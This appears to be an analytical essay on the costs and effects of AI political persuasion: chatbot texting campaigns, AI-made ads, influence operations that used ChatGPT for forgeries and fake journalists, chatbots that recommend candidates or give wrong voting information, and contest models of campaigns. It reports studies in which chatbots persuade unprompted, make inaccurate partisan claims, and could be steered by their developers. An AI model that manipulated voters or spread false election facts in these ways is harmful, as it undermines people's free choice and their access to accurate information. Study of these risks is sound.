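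A more persuasive model would help much more. Chen, Kalla and Le's newer models had about one and a half times the effect of a campaign video. If the chatbot in the Meta trial had kept that advantage for five weeks, a vote would have cost about $49. A larger model would also be worth its price here, because recruitment is so expensive that raising running costs tenfold would make a conversation only 12% more expensive.

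Better recruitment would also help. If twice as many people had replied to the same ads, a vote would have cost $37. Recruitment ads are easier to improve than persuasive ones because a campaign can simply count replies, whereas it has to pay for a survey to find out whether anyone changed their mind. AI could write hundreds of invitations, and the campaign could keep the one that drew the most replies. But that invitation might attract people who enjoy arguing with chatbots, and they may not be the voters the campaign can persuade.

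### How few people reply

In the unpaid Meta trial, fewer than 0.4% of the accounts the ads reached led to a conversation. The $1 reward raised this to 1.2%, or 0.9% counting only people who typed at least two messages.

A real campaign got a similar response by text message. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The messages introduced a virtual assistant that could answer questions about the election. Over 10,000 people responded, or about 0.9%. If each text cost three cents (an invented but plausible price), each response would have cost about $3.30, close to the price of a conversation on Meta.

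Some of those responses may have been only a word or two. If each had the lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assume, the operation would have gained about 500 votes. Taylor won by a wide margin, and the number of responses doesn't show whether the assistant changed anyone's vote.

AI does little to get more people to answer the first message. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Republican strategist Eric Wilson says that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over when the voter replies.

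Clicks can also cost much more than they did in Chen and colleagues' trial, where they averaged 31 cents. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) describes four small social media ad campaigns that urged people to follow a reliable source of health information. Each new follower cost $164, and clicks cost between $2.17 and $4.19. At those click prices, if the same share of clickers went on to talk as in Chen's trial, a conversation with a chatbot would cost $26 to $50 and a vote $500 to $1,000. The ads targeted people who followed sources of misinformation, and such a narrow audience probably costs more to reach. A campaign looking for undecided voters in one state might face the same problem.

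Using AI for outreach may also damage a campaign's reputation. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described an attempt at outreach on an issue participants cared about and asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge it. The outreach came from either a human or an AI chatbot and aimed either to inform or to persuade. People found AI outreach less acceptable than human outreach and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future campaign contact.

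However, the AI label did not consistently make people less willing to take part in the conversation. This suggests that replies are scarce mainly because few people want to discuss politics with any campaign. But the participants were judging a description, and people may respond differently to an unexpected text.

### How many votes recruitment could gain

Even at a low price, a campaign can buy only as many conversations as people are willing to have. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States. By Chen and colleagues' estimate, talking to all of them would gain 5,500 votes nationwide. A state with 3% of the population would have about 3,300 of these users, enough for 165 votes.

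Meta offers a much larger audience. In the paid trial, 8,253 people saw the ad and 73 had a conversation of at least two messages. If the ad reached 130 million people, roughly half the country's adults, the same rate would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. This would cost around $4.2 million.

Chen and colleagues conclude that traditional methods are easier to scale, but their assumptions support this only weakly if a video ad keeps just 1% of its effect. They cite YouTube's estimate that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people, which would gain 21,000 votes at 1%. Inviting the same 42 million people to chat with an AI would gain about 18,600. If the ad keeps 14% of its effect, it would gain 294,000 votes, which supports the conclusion much more strongly.

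The 57,000 is probably too high. Chen and colleagues note that a university placed the ads, and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other organisations. Ad platforms also usually show an ad first to the people most likely to respond, so a $200 trial reaches some of the easiest people to recruit. A campaign that tried to reach half the country would have to pay to recruit many less interested people. Each additional conversation would therefore cost more, and returns to recruitment would diminish even if every conversation worked equally well.

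The people who do respond may also be harder to persuade than those who don't. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* argues that AI is more likely to reinforce existing patterns of exposure than to change them. If so, a campaign's chatbot will mostly attract people who already follow politics, and according to Zaller's theory, they are the best at rejecting arguments they don't like.

### Exposure against persuasiveness

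These results fit the argument of *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, a December 2025 essay, that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. The essay therefore criticises research that measures only how much a message persuades people who have seen it.

Suppose a typical post reaches 10,000 people and persuades 10 of them. Doubling its persuasiveness would raise that to 20, while reaching a hundred times as many people with a post of the same quality would raise it to 1,000. Tests of campaign ads suggest that even doubling persuasiveness would be hard. Among the presidential ads in Hewitt and colleagues' archive, an ad two standard deviations better than average was only about 1.8 times as persuasive as the average ad.

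Popular content may be less persuasive. Tucker (2012), in *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, used randomized tests of commercial video ads and found that those with more views did less to make people want to buy the product. Campaigns & Elections' *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?* reports a similar result from strategists' tests on Facebook, where the most engaging videos were not always the most persuasive. Jokes and surprises may get people to share a video without giving them a reason to change their minds. But lower persuasiveness would cancel the benefit of a larger audience only if it fell by the same factor as the audience grew. A video that is half as persuasive but reaches a hundred times as many people still has fifty times the total effect.

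A more serious objection is that campaigns can't simply choose a large audience. Few posts spread widely by themselves, and a campaign that buys impressions pays roughly a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many. On a fixed budget, a message that is twice as persuasive gains twice as many votes. The essay's argument explains why some content has far more influence than the rest, but is less useful for deciding how to spend a given sum.

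The claim that persuasiveness varies little is also safer for messages of the same kind than for a comparison between a conversation and an ad. In the paid Meta trial, 113 people saw the invitation for each person who had a conversation of at least two messages. A video ad would at least have played for all 113. Under Chen and colleagues' assumptions, a conversation has 100 times the effect of a video that someone encounters on YouTube, so the one conversation would have almost as much total effect as the video. If the experts' median guess is right, a conversation has only about seven times the effect, and the video would have far more effect in total.

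A persuader doesn't have to recruit people who are already talking to a chatbot, so the only cost of a political conversation with them is five cents of computation. If the conversation had the full lasting effect of 5 points from the surveys, a vote would cost about $1. Kalla's eight-week experiment suggests that the effect would be much smaller, but even at a tenth of that size, a vote would cost $10, far less than in any of the recruitment trials.

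## How AI reaches voters in practice

In the 2026 US midterms, AI made ads cheaper to produce and text messages cheaper to answer. Campaigns still had to pay to reach voters, and only about one in a hundred people they texted got into a conversation. Many more people ask chatbots such as ChatGPT about elections, with no campaign involved. The companies that build the chatbots have the most control over the answers, which campaigns can influence only indirectly. No published field experiment appears to have measured how talking to a modern AI model changes real votes.

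### AI text conversations

Some campaigns tried AI phone calls first. Before the 2024 elections, a congressional candidate in Pennsylvania used an AI caller named Ashley that could speak more than 20 languages. The news site iNFOnews reports that some people talked to it at length, but many gave one-word answers, as they might to a bank's automated phone system.

Most of the experiments in 2026 used text messages. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes one such system, from a company called Convos. A campaign supplies the candidate's biography, policies and event details. The system texts voters a short opening message, and an AI answers whoever replies. Convos encourages campaigns to disclose the AI in the first message, and says some people are more willing to reply when they know they're texting with an AI.

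Nobody knows how many campaigns used such services, because clients rarely want publicity. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 was about halfway to its target of 100 for the year. One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, who told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI". The price view predicts newcomers like Parsi, a long-shot candidate who adopted AI despite disliking it.

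The best-documented case is Convos's texting operation in the Wisconsin Supreme Court race. It produced more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a rate of 0.8% to 1.2%, which is close to the 0.9% in Wisconsin.

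Vector Political also said that 5% to 10% of people reply. The two claims are compatible if the higher one counts every reply, including requests to stop. If each of the 2.5 million texts went to a different person, 125,000 to 250,000 people would reply. The company says that 10% to 20% of people who reply exchange ten or more texts, which would mean 12,500 to 50,000 long conversations. These are the vendor's own figures, and nobody has checked them independently.

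Neither KSL nor Wisconsin Public Radio reports what the Wisconsin operation cost, and the companies' figures count replies and conversations, not votes.

Some of the value may be unrelated to persuasion. Convos gives campaigns details of the most common questions and complaints, and voters can text the same number again at any time before the election. But getting people to read the first message is becoming harder, because many voters have begun to ignore campaign texts, and Apple and other companies now filter some of these texts out of the main inbox.

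### AI-made advertisements

Campaigns also used AI to make many ads. They spent $187 million promoting them, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count by the journalism institute Poynter cited in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups accounted for about 90% of the ads.

The $187 million was spent on showing the ads, and an AI-made ad takes up as much airtime as a filmed one. Campaigns might have spent much of it on conventional ads if AI had not existed. The total shows how quickly campaigns changed the way they make ads, but not whether voters saw more ads because of AI.

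For a well-funded ad, AI's saving on production is small relative to total spending. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI as of September 4, with total spending of just under $80 million, or about $490,000 per ad. If AI saved the entire $15,000 that Hewitt and colleagues assumed an ad costs to produce, the sponsor of an average ad could buy about 3% more airtime.

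Saving the cost of making an ad matters much more to a small campaign than to a large one. A campaign with $35,000 would have $20,000 left for airtime after paying $15,000 for an ad. If the ad were free, the campaign could buy 75% more airtime.

AI-made content can also reach more voters when people share it. Fans of Spencer Pratt, a candidate in California, made many of the AI videos that brought him to public attention, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Cheap production let many more people make something that might spread, at no cost to the campaign. But AI-made ads may backfire because Americans distrust AI, according to the same article.

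The *2026 Member Survey* (2026) of the AAPC, an association of American political consultants, shows that members still use AI mainly for internal tasks. Even so, the share who thought AI had played a significant or moderate role in campaigns over the past year rose from 52% to 76%.

### Covert influence campaigns

Foreign influence campaigns also struggle to get noticed. In October 2026 OpenAI described Russian and Iranian operations that had used ChatGPT, and banned the accounts behind them (*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, The Record, 2026).

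The Iranian operators' AI-written social media comments seemed to attract little attention. The operators did better with seven fake journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those journalists' names. The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America as a front, apparently staffed by local people who didn't know its purpose, and used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them.

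AI made the articles and forgeries cheaper to make, but the operators reached people mainly through outlets and institutions that already had an audience or looked credible. This fits Simon and Altay's argument that trust is harder to produce than content.

An official denial shows that a claim spread, but not that it changed anyone's mind. OpenAI also sees only what people do with its own models, so its records would not include an operation that ran a freely available model on its own computers. The most careful operators may work this way.

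### Voters who ask chatbots for advice

A persuader who could influence the answers of popular chatbots would not need to pay for voters' attention. In an October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, AP-NORC found that 21% of US adults, about 55 million people, had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, or planned to.

Other estimates are lower. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a May survey of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% planned to get political information from chatbots. Young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to do so. Many more people probably see AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results without choosing to consult an AI.

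Actual use may also be much lighter than the polls suggest. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that research commissioned by a Democratic-aligned firm estimated that people ask chatbots 650,000 political questions a week. At that rate, 55 million people would need more than a year and a half to ask one question each. Either the estimate is too low, or many people who told pollsters they would use AI never did.

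People who ask chatbots how to vote are a valuable audience because they have chosen to pay attention. Several voters told NPR (*People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, 2026) that they use chatbots for down-ballot races with little news coverage. Television ads also work best in these races, so a persuader with influence over chatbots could increase both N, the number of people reached, and p, the chance of persuading each one.

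### What chatbots tell voters

Chatbots vary in whether they recommend candidates. NOTUS describes research in which they would not endorse candidates. In NPR's October article, ChatGPT told a West Virginia voter that it shouldn't tell people how to vote, but spent hours comparing candidates against that voter's priorities. However, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that chatbots did recommend candidates. The wording of the question, the model and the date could all explain the difference.

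A chatbot can also affect votes by getting facts wrong. McQue describes a test of seven chatbots, conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 14% of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or outdated. A voter who gets the wrong deadline may lose the chance to vote, even if their views haven't changed.

AI answers could also influence voters by leaving out candidates. In tests of nearly 1,000 AI answers, the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in 88.9% of queries about governor's races. Arizona, with a large and changing field, accounted for most of the gaps. Someone who relies on such a list can't consider the candidates it omits, who are probably often the less well-known ones.

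### Who controls the answers

Campaigns have some influence over chatbots' answers to voters because many chatbots search the web before they answer. In research that NOTUS describes, chatbots repeatedly cited the campaign website of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, because its policy pages were detailed and clearly labelled. A candidate who publishes little may get a less detailed description. Some campaigns now pay for Campsight, a service that monitors the answers ChatGPT and Google's AI give about them, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026).

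Heavy campaign spending doesn't guarantee that chatbots will rank a candidate highly. Tom Steyer spent more than $200 million of his own money in California's primary for governor and came third. Stocktonia, a California news site, reports a case study by the progressive group Run for Something in which chatbots ranked Steyer sixth on affordability, the cost of living and education funding. The group argues that this contributed to his defeat. But the chatbots may have just repeated a reputation Steyer already had, and the rankings alone don't show how many voters saw them.

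The companies that build chatbots have much more direct control. They choose the training data, sources and instructions, and can change the answers for every user at once. In February 2026, during the States United study, Google's AI began giving lists of links instead of written summaries. The change was to format rather than political content, but it shows how quickly a company can alter what voters read.

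Even a tiny effect could matter if a developer wanted to favour a candidate. Shifting the votes of 0.1% of 55 million people would gain 55,000 votes. That is about as many as a campaign might gain by inviting half the country's adults on Meta to talk to a chatbot, under the generous assumptions used earlier. But the votes would be spread across the country, and most would not fall in close races.

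None of these findings shows that a company has deliberately steered voters. OpenAI says it monitors its models for political bias. Outsiders can test for bias by asking the same questions repeatedly, but answers that depend on a user's earlier conversations are harder to check. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that hidden training methods and choices of sources make it difficult to know what biases affect the answers.

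### Persuasion that nobody asked for

A chatbot might influence voters even if nobody tells it to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated thousands of conversations that started from Reddit questions, including some about politics. They gave some models no instruction to persuade, and had another AI label any persuasive techniques in the replies. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human answers to the same questions.

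The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the techniques included logical argument and encouragement, so almost any useful answer that gives a reason would count as persuasive. Poungpeth and colleagues also simulated the users, so there were no real beliefs to measure. Batista suggests that in practice chatbots may mainly strengthen existing views, since they tend to please their users. People would then become more confident without changing their votes.

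Kalla's eight-week experiment is better evidence, and it found little effect even from a chatbot that argued whenever politics came up. Chatbots that people use specifically to decide how to vote could still have more influence, because politics comes up in every conversation.

Experiments with neutral voting guides suggest that the effect depends on how much people already know. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either an AI chatbot or an ordinary digital guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions, but had no clear effect on whether they reported voting or how they voted. In *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), a chatbot taught people about party positions without changing their opinion of the parties.

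Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI guide that seemed to affect voters' choices. Among 2,474 Californians and Texans, people who used the guide reported choosing candidates who matched their policy views more closely than the comparison group's choices did. A neutral guide can do this by moving some people in each direction, with no net gain for either side. Voters' willingness to follow the guide's information would also give a biased guide more influence.

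### Whether anyone has measured an effect on votes

The closest field experiment predates modern chatbots. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, tested voting reminders from Resistbot, a service that people were already using to message Congress. The reminders, which told users where and when to vote, raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election, a large effect for an impersonal message. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* describes much weaker results for ordinary campaign texts.

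Resistbot's users had chosen the service and were politically active, so an AI that people had not signed up for might not do as well. The message was also a simple reminder, not an attempt to change anyone's choice of candidate.

There is now good evidence that AI can get people to act within an experiment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But the researchers recruited people for the conversations, whereas campaigns that text strangers must first get them to reply.

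An experiment on AI texting could easily miss a real effect if it compared everyone who got a text with everyone who didn't. Suppose a conversation raises turnout by 5 points and 0.9% of people reply, which was the reply rate in Wisconsin. The average effect on everyone texted is then 0.045 points. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 19 million people in each group, about three times Wisconsin's population.

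A better design would wait until people reply and then randomly assign them to a persuasive or a neutral conversation, as Kalla and Broockman did at voters' doors. About 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect a 5-point effect on turnout. Wisconsin's operation had more than 10,000 replies, so such a trial would not need many more texts than campaigns already send.

Measuring candidate choice would be harder because researchers would have to survey people afterwards. If a tenth of 10,000 participants responded, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 9 points or more.

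## What happens when both sides use AI

AI can change many people's minds without changing an election's result, because both sides can use it. The effects of two equal campaigns should roughly cancel out. If one side is richer, whether cheaper persuasion widens its lead depends on how persuasion changes with spending. The effects are least likely to cancel out where only one side campaigns, or where one company's AI advises voters on both sides.

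### Two models of a contest

Economists model elections, lawsuits and wars as contests, in which each side's success depends on both sides' efforts. In the best-known model, from the economist Gordon Tullock, the ratio of the efforts counts. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, contrasts it with a model in which the difference counts. If side A airs A ads and side B airs B ads, the two models are:

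ratio model: A's share of the vote = Aᵐ ÷ (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

difference model: A's share of the vote = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (A − B)))

The constants m and k set how strongly advertising affects the vote.

Suppose A airs 12,000 ads and B airs 10,000. At 0.018 points per 100 ads, the estimate of Sides and colleagues for presidential races, A's lead of 2,000 ads is worth 0.36 points of vote share. Both models can reproduce this, with m at about 0.08 or k at 0.0000072. (If m were 1, A would get 54.5% of the vote, far more than the television studies support.)

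Suppose both sides air ten times as many ads. The ratio is still 1.2 to 1, so under the ratio model A's advantage stays at 0.36 points. Under the difference model, A's lead grows to 20,000 ads, worth 3.6 points. Sides and colleagues recorded no presidential lead larger than 10,517 ads, so that lead is far outside their data. A would have to air almost 1,900 ads a day in a single media market over the 64 days they studied.

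In the ratio model, as Hirshleifer points out, a side that makes no effort loses everything, however little its opponent does. But a real candidate who airs no ads still gets votes from party loyalty and news coverage. One way to fix this flaw is to set m to 1 and count that other support as a fixed number of extra ads for each side. It takes about 128,000 extra ads per side to reproduce the 0.36 points. The table shows how far A's vote share rises above 50% under each model.

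| Ads by A and B | Difference model | Ratio model | Ratio model with fixed support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 and 10,000 | 0.36 points | 0.36 points | 0.36 points |
| 120,000 and 100,000 | 3.6 points | 0.36 points | 2.1 points |
| 3,000 and 1,000 | 0.36 points | 2.2 points | 0.38 points |
| 12,000 and none | 2.2 points | 50 points | 2.2 points |

Under the plain ratio model, a lead of 2,000 ads is worth six times as much when both sides advertise little than when both advertise heavily. Sides and colleagues found a fairly straight line, which is evidence against that model. But the first and last columns are almost identical at ordinary volumes, so television data can't be used to tell them apart. They would differ noticeably only if campaigns advertised far more than any has so far.

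Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya report that economists can derive the ratio form from four different kinds of assumptions. That helps explain its popularity, but it isn't evidence that elections follow it.

### Whether cheaper persuasion helps the richer side

Each model implies a response curve for the two sides. Taking the natural logarithm (ln) of the ratio between their vote shares gives:

ratio model: ln(A's share ÷ B's share) = m × (ln A − ln B)

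difference model: ln(A's share ÷ B's share) = k × (A − B)

Under the ratio model, each side's persuasive effect grows with the logarithm of the number of ads it airs. If both sides air ten times as many ads, both gain equally and the gap between their effects stays the same. The same increase makes the gap ten times as large under the difference model, because each side's effect is proportional to its number of ads.

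If the votes gained from extra spending level off, a lower price for both parties shrinks the richer party's lead. In the simple model of reach and acceptance, a party that spends $120,000 gains about 909 votes and a rival that spends $100,000 gains about 865, a lead of about 45. If the price of impressions halves for both, they gain 992 and 982 votes, and the lead falls to 10. The richer party had already reached almost everyone, so the lower price helps its rival more.

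If budgets are fixed, cheaper persuasion favours the richer side when each extra message adds the same effect, neither side when the effect grows logarithmically with the number of messages, and the poorer side when the effect levels off. So far, each extra television ad seems to add about as much as the one before, so cheaper ads would probably help the richer side at first. The effect of AI conversations may level off much sooner, because only about one in a hundred people reply to a campaign's texts. Once a rich campaign has texted every voter, it has few willing people left to talk to, however cheap the conversations become.

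Campaigns might keep the same budgets even when messages get cheaper. Suppose winning is worth the same amount to both sides, and each chooses its spending to get the most value for its money. Under the ratio model, each side then spends a fraction m ÷ 4 of what winning is worth, whatever a message costs. With m at 0.08, that is 2%. If messages became ten times cheaper, both sides would send ten times as many for the same money, and neither would gain.

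### Voters who hear both sides

In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how people respond to competing arguments, using issues such as a plan to limit urban growth. When people saw equally strong arguments from both sides, the effects tended to cancel out and people relied on their own values. A strong argument usually had more influence than a weak one, even when people saw the weak one more often.

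In a 2010 follow-up, Chong and Druckman found that people who received opposing messages at different times generally gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Two equally persuasive campaigns may therefore not cancel out if one reaches people later than the other.

No published experiment appears to have had voters talk to both candidates' AIs before choosing between them. In the American, Canadian and Polish election experiments, each person heard only one side. The closest evidence comes from research on AI debate, a proposed way of supervising advanced AI in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges which is right.

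*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people whether factual claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. In 448 sessions they questioned two AIs that argued against each other, and in another 448 they questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong.

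People with mainstream views changed their answer in 24% of the debates, compared with 38% of the sessions with a single AI. Those who had started with the right answer gave it up about 60% of the time when a lone AI argued against it, but only about 13% of the time when a second AI defended it. The pattern was weaker among sceptics.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer model and little-known scientific topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. A single AI adviser produced no improvement in people's answers. Reading both sides raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 58%, which is still not much better than guessing between two answers.

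These experiments suggest that a misleading AI is much less persuasive when it faces an opponent. But one side was always factually right, which probably helped its AI. Where voters disagree about values, neither side has that advantage, and the arguments might cancel out more completely.

Few voters would talk to both sides' AIs. If 1% of voters reply to each campaign, and replying to one makes a voter no more likely to reply to the other, then 99% of the people who talk to one side's AI never talk to the other side's. Each AI could persuade its own listeners almost unopposed, and the election result could still stay the same if both reached similar numbers of voters and persuaded them equally well.

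### Attacking the other side's AI

A campaign can also respond to a rival's AI by telling voters not to trust it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how well this works. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to change each person's mind over three rounds of messages.

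Before the conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group saw no warning, and another read a general warning that AI can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party. The fourth read the same warning as the third, plus facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party. Republicans saw a photo of Altman with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats saw one of him with Donald Trump.

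| Warning | Fall in agreement with the belief, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% (95% interval 9% to 35%) |
| Same, with facts and a photo of Altman | 0.86 | 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%) |

The general warning made almost no difference, but the strongest warning cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between the parties. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote and argued back more, so the warning seems to have made them resist the AI's arguments rather than ignore them.

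Even the strongest warning removed less than half of the AI's effect. The reduction might be smaller in a campaign, because participants read the warning just before they talked to the AI, while a voter might have seen it weeks earlier. The experiment also tested only one short conversation with one model. The warnings made participants less likely to give up beliefs that economists consider mistaken, so attacks on an AI's neutrality can also make it less effective at correcting errors.

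Other research suggests that warnings work best when they reveal someone's aim to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by at least 2 points on each of the 60 British policy positions tested. A plain label had only a small effect. The statistical method pulls the estimates for different issues toward one another, so the protection may vary more across issues than these results suggest. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that, in two studies with 3,208 people, a warning that people can instruct AI to persuade or manipulate gave some protection.

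Both parties can use such warnings. If they do, AI becomes less persuasive for everyone, which helps whichever candidate was already ahead.

### When one side adopts AI first

The ratio model predicts no change when both sides air ten times as many ads. If only A does, however, it predicts that A's vote share in the earlier example would rise from 50.4% to about 54.9%. This again extrapolates far beyond the data, but it shows why equal access to AI matters.

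The side with AI could also have an advantage in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that AI moved attitudes 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did, and 4.1 points more than coached champion debaters. But if each side talked to only 1% of voters, a 5.9-point advantage per conversation would add about 0.06 points across the electorate, even if every point of attitude change became a point of vote share. The number of conversations probably matters more, because a campaign with AI doesn't need extra staff to hold more of them.

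An early lead in using AI may not last long, because rivals can rent the same models. Adoption can still be uneven, as in the 2026 midterms, when most AI-made ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Because persuasion fades, a lead matters most if the other side still hasn't caught up by the final weeks of the campaign.

### When a race has no organised opponent

A persuader in a neglected local race may have no opponent with the money or motive to reply. Hirshleifer shows how this can happen even when both sides are free to compete. In one example using the difference model, winning is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66 and takes 93% of the prize. The second spends nothing, because matching its opponent would cost more than it could gain.

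Cheaper persuasion could bring the weaker side back into the race. If each unit of spending in this example became twice as effective for both sides, the stronger side would need to spend only about 43 units when its rival spent nothing. The weaker side could then gain by outspending it. But this requires a group that is ready to compete. If one outside group entered hundreds of small races at once, each local candidate would have to notice and respond separately.

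Opponents may also not know what they need to answer, because conversations with a chatbot are private. Anyone can watch a television ad and prepare a reply, but a rival campaign might never learn which claims an AI made to which voters.

### When one company's AI advises both sides' voters

Equal access to AI doesn't make a contest fair if the AI favours one side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that the companies that build the most persuasive models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Power would then move from the campaigns to these companies, even if every campaign could use the same model.

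A model may also work better for one side than the other without anyone intending it. In the 2024 US experiment, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters further than the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters. Differences between the two groups of voters could explain this gap as easily as differences in the AI's performance. But *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the AIs arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three of the American, Canadian and Polish experiments.

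*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes a similar imbalance among 616 people in Britain, some of whom had spoken conversations with an AI about feminism. The AI moved opinion about two and a half times as far when arguing one side as when arguing the other. It also moved opinion when the researchers gave it no position to defend.

If a chatbot that many voters consult favoured one candidate, the other candidate couldn't cancel out the bias by using the same chatbot. Rival AI companies would offset it only if their models leaned the other way and reached similar voters.

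Distrust partly limits this influence. Even without a warning, Republicans in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. People who suspect a bias may discount what the chatbot tells them, but that doesn't protect voters who haven't noticed one.
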